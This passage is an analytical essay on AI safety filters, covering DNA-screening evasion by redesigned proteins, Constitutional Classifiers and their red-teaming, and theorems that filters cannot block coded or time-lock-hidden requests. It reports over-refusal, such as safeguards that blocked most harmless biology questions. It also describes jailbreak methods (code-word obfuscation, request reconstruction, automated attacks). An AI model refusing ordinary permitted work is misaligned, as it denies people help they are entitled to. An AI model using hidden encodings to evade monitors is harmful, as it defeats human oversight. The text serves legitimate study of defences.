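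Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published their full results in *Science* in October 2025. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* reports that existing tools could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences. The researchers had generated 76,080 of these sequences from 72 hazardous proteins, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), and sent them to the developers of four screening programs. The programs flagged nearly all of the proteins in their natural form, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*.

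Before the patch, the programs varied greatly in how well they caught the redesigned versions. *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news account saying that two programs did fairly well, one gave mixed results and a fourth missed most of the variants. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one program flagged about 23%. This gap matters because a customer turned away by one company can try another.

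Three of the four developers then updated their software. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the study by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that the tools then detected an average of 97% of the sequences that computer predictions rated more likely to keep their original function. About 3% of those still got through. Ticong also gives a post-upgrade average of 72%, which probably covers all the designs, including many that would never have worked and that matter little if missed.

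The researchers predicted the shape of each protein by computer, without making any of them, and treated a close resemblance to the original as a sign that it might still work. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, using harmless proteins in the laboratory in place of the dangerous ones. They found that designs with the right predicted shape did not necessarily keep their activity. They concluded that current design software can't reliably rewrite a protein so that it both works and escapes screening, and that finding out which designs work takes a lot of time, skill and money. The miss rates from before the patch therefore overstate the danger, perhaps by a wide margin. The remaining 3% could contain many working toxins or hardly any.

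*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) later made the test harder by cutting redesigned sequences into fragments. Two of the four patched programs still recognised the sequences from fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, or letters of DNA, without further changes. Of the other two, one missed many hazardous fragments and one flagged too many harmless ones, though newer versions of both did better. Every program's detection rate fell as the fragments became less like the natural protein, which is what one would expect of a filter that works by resemblance, however well its developers have patched it.

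Screening by resemblance can also flag harmless sequences. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes a test of BLAST, the standard program for comparing biological sequences, in which an average of 34% of results wrongly pointed to a pathogen or toxin. A person has to review each of these errors, which limits how far an operator can loosen the criteria for a match.

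Still, the patched tools are a good argument for matching. They catch the natural sequences and most of the plausible redesigns, and evading them now takes far more expertise than copying a sequence from a public database. Demand for dangerous sequences also seems to be very low. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity policy at the DNA company Twist Bioscience, said at a news briefing that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins, Science News reports. The larger gap may be in coverage, since AIChE notes that screening is voluntary and that some laboratories can buy machines to make DNA in-house. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* argues that free, automated screening, which can run on such machines and keep orders private, might persuade hesitant countries to regulate. A slow or expensive check would be much less likely to persuade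 them.

Experts disagree about how long matching will remain useful. Schneier, a security researcher, expects AI's ability to create something deadly to improve faster than its ability to detect the components. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* suggests that screening may keep pandemic agents out of general reach for many years, while protein design gradually undermines it. So far the evidence favours the second view. In July 2026 Wittmann and colleagues judged the patched programs effective against the design software in wide use, which mostly can't produce proteins different enough to escape them. Software that could design working proteins with almost no resemblance to natural ones would make these programs useless. The researchers want screeners to be able to predict what a sequence does before such software exists, but no system that could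 do this was ready for use when they wrote.

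## The case for filtering meaning

A meaning filter is supposed to judge text by the idea it expresses rather than the wording it resembles. DNA screeners can't yet do the equivalent, which is to judge a sequence by what it does rather than what it resembles. Patent judges have tried something similar since the 1850s, and their test and its limits apply fairly well to filters.

### Equivalents in patent law

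A patent's *claims* are the sentences that define what its owner controls. If courts enforced only the literal words, a competitor could change one trivial detail and legally sell the invention. Under the *doctrine of equivalents*, the owner can also sue over a product that falls outside the words of a claim but differs from it only insubstantially.

Linde Air Products owned a patent on a flux, a material used in electric welding, whose claims covered a mixture of calcium fluoride and silicates of alkaline earth metals, a family that includes calcium and magnesium. A rival flux was nearly the same but replaced magnesium with manganese, which isn't in that family. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Graver Tank & Mfg. Co., Inc. v. Linde Air Products Co* (1950), Justice Jackson wrote for the majority that the rival flux infringed anyway. His test for an equivalent was whether it does substantially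 the same job in substantially the same way and gets the same result. The two fluxes made the same welds, chemists testified that the two metals behaved alike in many reactions, and older patents had already described manganese in welding fluxes. Jackson expected copyists to disguise what they took, and he called exact duplication "a dull and very rare type of infringement". On this point, patent law is closer to the problem of filter evasion than copyright law is.

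Justice Black argued in dissent that the public should be able to rely on the words of a claim, and that anyone may use what the owner did not claim. The inventors had tested manganese themselves, and the Court had already struck down their broader claims that covered it. Users of a chat service could similarly object to meaning filters because nobody can work out beforehand how a trained classifier will score a sentence, while anyone can check one against a published blocklist.

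The Supreme Court kept the doctrine in 1997 but narrowed it. The patent in that case covered purifying dye at a pH of approximately 6.0 to 9.0, and a competitor ran a similar process at a pH of 5.0. In *Warner-Jenkinson Company v. Hilton-Davis Chemical Co*, Justice Thomas (1997) wrote that courts must compare the two processes one element at a time, and must not read any element so broadly that it no longer limits the patent. An applicant who narrowed a claim to make it patentable can't use the doctrine to win back what they gave up. Thomas also wrote that the infringer's intent is irrelevant, and noted wide agreement that the test of function, way and result often works poorly outside mechanics.

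Jackson's test works well for the tea recipe. The reply about two spoons of tea and 180 seconds does the same job as the banned sentence, in the same way, with the same result. But a recipe for leaving the leaves in cold water overnight produces tea in a different way, so a patent on the hot method might not cover it. An operator who wanted nobody to learn to make tea would still want to block it. A meaning filter has to reach further than the patent doctrine, which protects one way of getting a result, because an operator usually worries about the result itself. The rule about elements then matters even more. A history of the tea trade shares its subject with the recipe but contains none of the steps, so a filter that blocks it has matched only the topic.

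The trial judge in the flux case heard roughly three weeks of evidence and visited laboratories to watch the welding. A chat service has to make millions of such decisions, each in a moment, so its developers have to train a model to make them.

### How developers build a meaning filter

Anthropic gives one of the more detailed accounts of this process in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The method begins with a set of plain-language rules, called a constitution, that lists harmful categories, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. A constitution that treated tea as the hazard would forbid brewing instructions but permit kettle reviews, histories of the tea trade and recipes for coffee. The harmless list is essential for limiting needless refusals, because without permitted examples a classifier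 can learn to treat the whole subject as forbidden.

A language model then writes examples for each category. This model was trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse, since an ordinary model would decline to write the harmful examples. It writes requests, then harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removes any refusals.

Programs then paraphrase the examples, translate them, wrap them in known jailbreaking techniques and combine these changes, and every altered copy keeps the label of the original. This step does the most to separate a meaning filter from a wording filter. If a hundred versions of the tea recipe in ten languages are all labelled "harmful", a classifier that relies on the word "steep" will get most of them wrong, and training will push it to rely on something the versions share. That should be the idea, but nothing guarantees that the classifier has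 learned it, and some guard models still change their labels when a text is reworded. Sharma and colleagues found that detection generally improved with larger classifiers, more examples and more kinds of rewording.

The developers add a large pool of ordinary harmless text and train a language model on the whole collection to give each text a score for how likely it is to be harmful. Their output check gives a new score after every *token*, a word or piece of a word, and each score estimates whether the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. With s₁ as the score after the first token and t as the threshold, the service stops the answer at token n if

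max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) ≥ t.

The service can therefore show an answer while the model is still writing it, but it can't take back what the user has already read.

Someone also has to choose the threshold t. In the general filter formula, the set P of permitted texts becomes the texts that score below t, so a lower threshold permits less. Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false positives, such as wrongly flagging no more than 5% of single requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Within those limits, they chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks. Training can't set the limits, because they depend on how many innocent people the operator is willing to turn away.

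### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems, and their best-known figures come from different ones.

The first was a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers tested it by *red-teaming*, in which people try to break a system so that its developers can learn how it fails. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a single strategy that could get answers to ten forbidden questions. The researchers estimated that participants spent about 4,720 hours in total, but they report "over 3,000" hours because the estimate ranged from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 submitted reports described a strategy that got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave.

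That result is a little weaker than it sounds. In nine reports, attackers got answers to more than six questions at the half-detail level, which would count as a universal jailbreak if the definition required only that level of detail on most of the questions. No report had more than five questions answered in full detail. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which is far too much for a commercial service, and a filter that refuses so much can stop attackers more easily.

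Two methods accounted for most of the strongest reports. Participants reworded a harmful question until it sounded innocent, or they drew out very long answers that scored well because of their length. The researchers think that both exploited the scoring more than the filter. The filter failed at its main task only if a reworded question still drew out the dangerous details. When the answer was textbook knowledge, the filter was right to let it through and the scoring was wrong. Sharma and colleagues admit that their scoring did not reliably distinguish these cases.

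The second system covered only chemical weapons and had a longer list of harmless categories. In automated tests, it blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of its training, while the same model without classifiers blocked 14%. It raised refusals on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and required 23.7% more computation. But the 3,000 hours of human red-teaming tested the prototype, so those results and the 0.38-point increase come from different filters. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that a bug bounty on the first generation had found one universal jailbreak.

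A filter that stops only some attempts can still be valuable if the harmful project has many steps. In a simple model from Sharma and colleagues, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting one at every step of a ten-step project is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The calculation assumes that success at one step is unrelated to success at the next. That assumption fails for a universal jailbreak, because the same strategy works on most of the steps, which is why the researchers concentrate on universal jailbreaks.

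### Judging an answer together with its request

The first generation used one classifier for requests and another for answers, so neither processed the whole exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two classes of attack that exploited this. *Reconstruction attacks* scatter a harmful request through harmless material for the model to reassemble. *Output obfuscation* gets the model to answer in disguised terms.

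Suppose a user tells the model to call tea leaves "buttons" and the pot "the drawer". An answer about leaving two spoonfuls of buttons in the drawer for three minutes conveys nothing about tea to a classifier that receives only the answer, but the user knows the code and can read it easily. What a text conveys depends partly on what its reader already knows, so a filter that examines only half of an exchange may not have enough information to judge the meaning of either half.

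Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one *exchange classifier*, which scores the request and then keeps scoring the answer together with the request. To compare the designs, they counted *high-risk vulnerabilities*, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, less than half the rate.

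Two vulnerabilities are weak evidence of an improvement. At the older design's rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four, and even without any improvement, chance would give two or fewer about one time in five. The time spent on the attacks is somewhat stronger evidence. Four attacks on the older design worked on all eight questions, and their inventors reported spending an average of 27 hours on them. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

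The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the pair it replaced, so the researchers split the work into a two-stage *cascade*. A lightweight classifier scores every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the traffic, to a second classifier that is more accurate but needs more computation. Only the second classifier can trigger a refusal. The first can therefore be oversensitive without annoying anyone, because flagging a harmless exchange only sends it for a second check.

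Participants in the bounty programme made 569,000 attempts on this cascade, competing for bounties of up to $35,000, and none found an attack that worked on all eight questions. According to a footnote, expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. A long run of failed attacks is therefore evidence about the attackers as well as the filter, and better-equipped attackers may succeed.

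The final version replaces the cheap classifier with a probe on the protected model's internal activity. At each token the probe takes a weighted sum of the model's internal values, h, and converts it to a probability of harm:

p = σ(w·h + b),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model has already computed h in order to write its answer, so the probe costs almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of one mid-sized open-weight model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

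Two changes to the probe's training help it respond to meaning instead of individual words. First, its score is averaged over 16 consecutive tokens, so a single alarming word can't get a harmless answer flagged, as it would with a blocklist. Second, the training gives the most weight to the points where the probe is most confident of harm. This matters because many harmful answers open harmlessly. If explaining tea were harmful, for example, the answer might begin with boiling some water. Without the weighting, the probe would learn to flag boiling water because some answers that mention it go on to explain tea.

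The probe and the separate classifier also tend to make different mistakes, which is what defence-in-depth needs. Their scores agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, and combining them stopped more attacks than using either alone. Anthropic argues that an attacker will find it harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its output. That seems plausible, but the tests of the probe alone used a stored set of about 7,000 exchanges, not people trying to fool it.

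In the finished system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the separate classifier, and a nearly equal mix of the two scores decides the outcome. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the system and found no attack that worked on all eight questions. The one high-risk vulnerability they found, after 30 hours, worked on more than five of the eight, so "no universal jailbreak" is true only if "universal" means all eight.

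| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on live traffic | Computation added (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Cascade with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

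Together, the three newer designs had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the older rate. This combined result is better evidence in favor of judging whole exchanges than any single row of the table. The researchers also gave participants sample questions and scoring guides in the last two rounds, which probably made those tests harder for the filters.

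The reduction in false positives is less clear. Anthropic compares the new flag rate of 0.05% with the 0.38-point rise in the 2025 paper and calls it an 87% drop. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of live traffic. The finished system refuses about a third less than that, and slightly more than either of the designs in between. The large and certain improvement is in computation, since the finished filter needs about a thirtieth as much as the first one did.

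### What disguise costs the attacker

A model may give worse answers when its output is disguised. Cunningham and colleagues tested this with two concealment methods that split up the request and disguised the output. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without any disguise, 32.3% under one method and 49% under the other.

Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The first method removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half. After either method, the model would be a poor source of answers for an attacker who lacks the expertise to tell right ones from wrong ones.

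These results affect how far merger applies to filters. An attacker will accept a clumsy wording that a copyright judge would discount, but only if it preserves the content. The results suggest that such wordings often lose some of it. A filter that blocks all but very awkward disguises may therefore still deny the attacker much of the idea.

The difference between the two scores is a reason for caution, though. If one disguise lowers the model's score so much less than another, a third may lower it even less, and attackers have every reason to look for it. Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers can find one. The test also used a model from 2025, and a more capable model might lose less when it has to work in code.

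### Attacks and repairs in 2026

In February 2026 a team led from the UK AI Security Institute published a fully automated attack on filters of this kind. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) report in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that it produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers and also defeated the classifier that checks requests to GPT-5. A program therefore broke filters that had withstood thousands of hours of human effort, just as experts with automated tools had broken the cascade. The number of hours a filter withstands red-teaming is a poor measure of its security if software can search for attacks.

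A defender can respond by retraining, as Anthropic did after Amazon's researchers jailbroke Fable 5. According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), the jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls, and the model was back with a new classifier by 1 July. The constitution and the synthetic examples make such repairs fairly quick because developers can describe a new class of attack, generate many versions of it and retrain. The new classifier's success rate of over 99% applies to a technique the developers already knew, so it doesn't predict how well the classifier would block a new one.

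In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It also gave the model's cybersecurity classifiers a wider safety margin because the model was more capable, accepting that they would block some harmless requests. Each miss can do more harm when the model is more dangerous, so the developer has reason to lower the threshold for blocking even if the classifier is no worse than before.

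### False positives at scale

Even a flag rate of 0.05% adds up on a large service. If a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of ten million harmless exchanges, it stops

10,000,000 × 0.0005 = 5,000

of them. Suppose the same traffic contains 100 harmful exchanges and the filter catches 95. Of its 5,095 flags, fewer than 2% are correct, so almost everyone it blocks is innocent. An operator can reasonably withhold an answer on the strength of such a flag, but shouldn't accuse the user of anything. At a rate of 0.38% the wrong flags would number 38,000, and at the prototype's 44% they would exceed four million.

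The errors are also uneven across subjects. Suppose 20,000 of the ten million exchanges are about biology, and half of the 5,000 wrong flags fall on them. The service then wrongly blocks one biology exchange in eight, while its average error rate remains 0.05%. Sharma and colleagues found a larger increase in wrong refusals on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. The average has also risen since. Anthropic reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards on Fable 5 triggered in under 5% of sessions at launch. That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05%, because a session can contain many exchanges, but Anthropic described the tuning as conservative.

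The biosecurity organisation SecureBio measures both kinds of error in biology with 542 questions written by specialists. A model should refuse to answer the hazardous ones for the general public and should answer the rest, which are harmless, though some are close to the line. *BioTIER* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, compared 52 models and found that how well they refused the hazardous questions varied by more than 90 percentage points. It concludes that a model can refuse more hazardous questions without refusing more biology questions in general.

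Later results suggest that this holds only up to a point. SecureBio (2026), in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the hazardous questions but answered only 37.3% of the harmless ones on 29 October 2026. A week later it answered 56.7% of the harmless questions and refused almost the same share of the hazardous ones, so at least part of the overblocking had been unnecessary. Grok 4.7 answered 97% to 99% of the harmless questions and refused about 80% of the hazardous ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam, another recent model, answered 97.2% of the harmless questions and refused 64.6% of the hazardous ones. Raising the refusal rate for hazardous questions from 65% to 80% may block few additional harmless questions, while raising it from 80% to 99% may block a great many, although these models differ in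 many other ways.

SecureBio also has some evidence that separate classifiers account for much of the refusing. When Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on hazardous questions rose from 46% to 74%, blocks from outside the model almost entirely replaced refusals in the model's own words.

A fixed set of questions can't measure how well a filter withstands someone who keeps trying. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from each of four models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 could each be broken for under $300, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. Fable 5's resistance had a serious drawback for biologists, because the model was then blocking almost every question about biology.

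## The case that no text filter can give a guarantee

Tests like FAR.AI's can only show that a filter has withstood the attacks tried so far. Two groups of computer scientists have each concluded that no filter can come with a proof that nobody will ever get past it. Their theorems are correct, but each rests on premises that a real service may not meet.

### Programs that nobody can judge in advance

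Glukhov and colleagues start from a 1953 theorem by the mathematician Henry Rice about what computer programs do, however they are written. If some programs have a certain behaviour, such as printing the tea recipe, and others don't, the theorem implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has that behaviour.

The argument builds on the halting problem. In 1936, Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. Suppose someone had a perfect detector of programs that print the tea recipe. They could take any program Q and write a new one that first runs Q with its printing switched off and then prints the recipe. The new program prints the recipe only if Q finishes, so the detector's result would also show whether Q finishes. Since no algorithm can do that for every Q, the perfect detector can't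 exist.

This matters for chat services because language models write code, and an operator may want to block code that works as malware. Glukhov and colleagues extend the point to requests. A user can give a model instructions for transforming its answer, and those instructions amount to a small program. An input check would have to predict their result, and in general the only way to find out is to run the model.

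Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't technically apply to real machines or to models that handle texts of limited length. A machine with finite memory must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, so an observer could settle every case by waiting, but the wait could be very long. Even 300 bits of memory, enough for about 37 letters, can be in 2³⁰⁰ states, or roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰. The researchers point to virus detection as evidence that judging programs is hard in practice too, especially when the people who wrote them are trying to avoid detection.

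Rice's theorem also leaves room for a filter that makes only one kind of mistake, though it rules out one that makes none. An operator could block every program that the filter can't verify as harmless. No recipe-printing program would get through, but many harmless programs would be blocked as well.

In *Position*, the version published the following year, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) concluded more broadly that no algorithm can universally determine whether a text is permissible. This is true because some texts are programs. It doesn't imply that an algorithm must fail on recipes, letters and other ordinary prose.

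### One forbidden word in four

The second result, Theorem 2 in the 2023 paper, applies to texts of limited length and doesn't depend on Rice's theorem. Readers can follow the proof with a very small example.

Suppose a tea shop's chatbot can reply with only one of four words: "kettle", "lemon", "pine" or "sugar". The shop's secret is that it smokes its leaves over pine wood, so a filter blocks the word "pine". One customer shares a code with the chatbot that swaps "pine" and "lemon". When this customer asks what gives the tea its flavour, the chatbot replies "lemon". The filter lets the word through, and the customer decodes it as "pine".

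Glukhov and colleagues assume that a meaning filter should treat a coded secret like the secret itself. If a text x is forbidden and g is a reversible recoding, then g(x) is also forbidden for any reader who can undo g. By that rule, "lemon" is forbidden for this customer. Another customer might share a code that swaps "pine" with "sugar", and a third might have one that swaps it with "kettle". A filter that receives only the chatbot's reply cannot determine which code the reader has, if any. If it must block every word that some reader might decode as "pine", it has to block all four, and the only other consistent policy is to forbid nothing.

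The general proof has the same steps. Suppose some texts up to a given length are permitted and others are forbidden. Let a be a permitted text and b a forbidden one. Some reversible recoding turns b into a, and the reader may know how to undo it, so a must be forbidden too. This contradicts the assumption, so P, the set of permitted texts, must contain either every text up to that length or none.

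Four words have 4! = 24 reversible recodings. Six of them turn "pine" into "lemon", six turn it into "kettle", six turn it into "sugar", and six leave it unchanged. If the customer and the chatbot have picked one of the 24 at random, all four replies are equally likely whatever the true answer is, so the reply alone gives the filter no information about the true answer. The one-time pad, a cipher that nobody can break even with unlimited computing power, works on the same principle.

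### Testing the premises of Theorem 2

An operator doesn't have to accept the proof's inference that the filter must block a word because a reader might know a code. Most customers who read "lemon" have no code, so the filter should let the word through for them. A rule based on the reply alone can't be right for every possible reader, but it could still be right for nearly all of them.

The theorem also assumes that the model can carry out whatever recoding the user describes. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged that 2023 models often made mistakes at this, and expected tools such as code interpreters to solve the problem. Models have improved greatly since then, but disguise still made Claude Opus 4 less accurate in the tests described earlier.

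The model must also be told to use a code, and a filter that reads requests may catch that instruction. The researchers say that their output theorem does not apply to a filter that considers the request and the answer together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. Reading both is not a complete solution, because well-known methods let two parties agree on a secret key through messages that anyone may read. A filter could therefore read the whole conversation and still be unable to decode the answer. It could detect the request for a coded answer and refuse it, but it would then also refuse people with honest reasons to ask for encrypted text.

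The premise about recodings is weaker than it looks, because a recoding made to fit the secret already contains the secret. To arrange the swap, the customer had to mention "pine". Likewise, in the general proof, only someone who knows b can write down the recoding that turns b into a particular innocent text. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a real attacker would need a rule that works whatever the answer turns out to be.

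In the tea shop, the customer could ask for the next word in alphabetical order, which would turn "pine" into "sugar". Such a rule is easy to find because three of the four possible replies are permitted. Real filters can be much stricter. Suppose an operator permits only 1,000 sentences, each fifty characters long. There are 27⁵⁰, or about 4 × 10⁷¹, strings of fifty letters and spaces, so the chance that a scrambled secret matches a permitted sentence is about 3 in 10⁶⁹. Glukhov and colleagues reach the same conclusion about lists of approved templates, though they warn that a user might still assemble a secret from several permitted answers.

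Theorem 2 is therefore most relevant to filters that pass text they can't decode. Blocking gibberish would stop the crudest codes, but a chat service has to allow ordinary sentences, and someone could hide a message in those.

### Messages that take time to open

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that in some cases a filter can't find such a message. The proofs rely on *time-lock puzzles*, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) compares such a puzzle to a box that nobody can open before a set time. The puzzles' usual purposes are harmless and include sealed-bid auctions, electronic voting and the timed release of documents (Ananth and Lin, 2026, *Quantum Time-Lock Puzzles in the Quantum Random Oracle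 Model*).

The original puzzle consists of repeated squaring. Its maker multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and picks a starting number r. To open the puzzle, someone has to square r, keep only the remainder after dividing by n, square that remainder, and so on, t times in all. The solution is

r^(2ᵗ) mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers working together should be hardly any faster than one.

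The maker has a shortcut because they know the two primes. For example, if p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 1,000, then n = 77 and a stranger has to do a thousand squarings. The maker can compute (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60 and replace the exponent 2¹⁰⁰⁰ with its remainder after division by 60, which is 16. Then 2¹⁶ = 65,536, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 77. The maker reaches this solution in fewer than twenty multiplications and can use it as the key to lock a message. With numbers this small, a stranger would soon spot a repeating pattern, but real puzzles use primes hundreds of digits long.

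Ball and colleagues' Theorem 1 concerns input checks, which they call *prompt filters*. They prove that for any source of innocent requests that vary enough, there is a model and a second source whose requests can get harmful answers from that model. They also prove that no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell these requests from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist.

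Suppose a gardener writes a letter to a chatbot and tosses a coin to settle every small choice, such as whether to ask about roses or tulips and whether to write "please". Those choices could instead encode a puzzle that locks away a question about tea. A well-made puzzle looks just like random tosses, so the letter would still resemble any other letter about gardening. The model in the proof recovers the puzzle from the wording, does the squarings to unlock the question, and answers it. A filter without time for the squarings cannot tell that the letter contains anything except gardening.

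This goes further than hiding a request in gibberish, because every word of the letter has its normal meaning. Even a perfect judge of what the letter means to an ordinary reader would pass it. The theorem doesn't apply to a service that accepts only a few fixed questions, since those leave no room for a hidden message.

"Much faster" here means that the filter is limited to fewer than about t^ε steps, where t is the number of steps the model can do and ε is some fixed number between 0 and 1. The proof doesn't give a value for ε. If it were one half, a model with a million steps would defeat filters limited to about a thousand. A filter that took a tenth as long as the model would have a hundred thousand steps, and the theorem as proved wouldn't cover it.

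Two further theorems in the 2025 paper cover much stronger filters, which may run as long as the model or longer, within the usual limits of practical computing. These theorems assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by publishing a key that attackers can use to encrypt their requests.

A defender might try rewording every request before the model receives it. In the gardening example this would probably work, because new wording would scramble the coin tosses. Ball and colleagues therefore prove another theorem, for filters that edit requests. It is based on research on watermarks, hidden patterns that identify text as a particular model's work. If a watermark can survive a certain class of edits, so can a hidden request. Nobody yet knows how to make a watermark that survives every meaning-preserving edit, so thorough rewording may remain a defence,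 though it would reduce accuracy somewhat when a request's exact wording matters.

### Answers whose harm comes later

The model built for Theorem 1 recovers the hidden question and then answers it in plain language, so an output check could still catch the tea recipe. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are trivial to build when it is easy to tell whether an answer is harmful. Their Theorem 4 deals with answers whose harm is hard to judge. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client.

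The theorem concerns measures of harm that represent what eventually happens in the world, which neither the model nor the filter can access. For any ordinary model, there is a second model and such a measure by which the second model's answers are harmful, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's answers. This holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The harmful content is hidden in a time-lock puzzle inside the answer, which the filter doesn't have time to solve but someone can solve later.

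The result is weaker than it may sound, because the researchers construct the measure of harm along with the model. In the basic version, the puzzle takes too long for any human reader to solve. They can make the puzzle shorter, but then the theorem covers only filters with correspondingly less time. The shorter puzzle is also more realistic, since a filter may have a second to check an answer, while the person who receives it can leave a computer running all weekend.

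Ball, Gluch and colleagues explain in the conference version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026) that their argument, unlike the earlier one by Glukhov and colleagues, doesn't need the user and the model to share a code that the filter lacks. It uses a time-lock puzzle, which anyone willing to spend the time can open.

### Judgment and intelligence

Ball and colleagues conclude from these theorems that developers can't separate an AI system's intelligence from its judgment. They mean that a weaker program outside a powerful, untrusted model can't make it safe by judging what goes in and comes out. In the 2026 version, they add that filtering requires access to the model's internals and about as much computation as the model itself.

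Ball and colleagues use this to criticise the "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and others proposed in 2025. It would explain the world without pursuing goals of its own, and could check what other AI systems do. Its designers accept that it must be as intelligent as the system it checks. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone who had a trustworthy, equally intelligent system would still use the untrusted one. One possible answer is that an operator may want a system that acts, which the Scientist AI isn't meant to do.

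The strength of this conclusion depends on whether filters are much weaker than the models they guard. They usually are, because a large filter would be slow and expensive. Ball and colleagues note that the largest model in Meta's Llama Guard series has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chat models. Later work such as *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) assumes this gap. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a class that Gluch taught at MIT, say that the theorem does not rule out a filter as powerful as the model. They add that such a filter might still be open to attacks designed for it, and that its owner would first have to make it trustworthy.

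The theorems also don't show that judgment inside a model works any better. Refusal training is an attempt to build in that judgment, and rephrased requests get past it too.

### How far the proofs reach

Ball and colleagues argue that a filter imposed from outside, for instance by a regulator who can't inspect a company's model, has to work on every model it might be applied to, so one counterexample is enough to defeat a general guarantee. This is their reply to the most obvious objection, that the models in these proofs are contrived. No developer would knowingly build a chatbot that searches gardening letters for locked questions and obeys them, and Ball and colleagues concede that their model "may exhibit contrived behavior".

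That reply is convincing for a regulator, or for a business that uses a model from a source it doesn't trust, but much less so for a developer who trained both the model and the filter. Marinov and Fitzgerald distinguish the worst case from the typical one. They explain that for every honest model there exists a malicious replacement that defeats the filter, but this doesn't mean that an attacker can already jailbreak a given model in use. The Quanta Magazine headline that AI protections "will always have holes" overstates the theorem.

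The constructed model also answers disguised requests as well as plain ones, because its makers designed it to solve the puzzles that hide them. An ordinary model may answer worse when it has to decode a hidden request, which gives a real filter some protection that the theorem leaves out.

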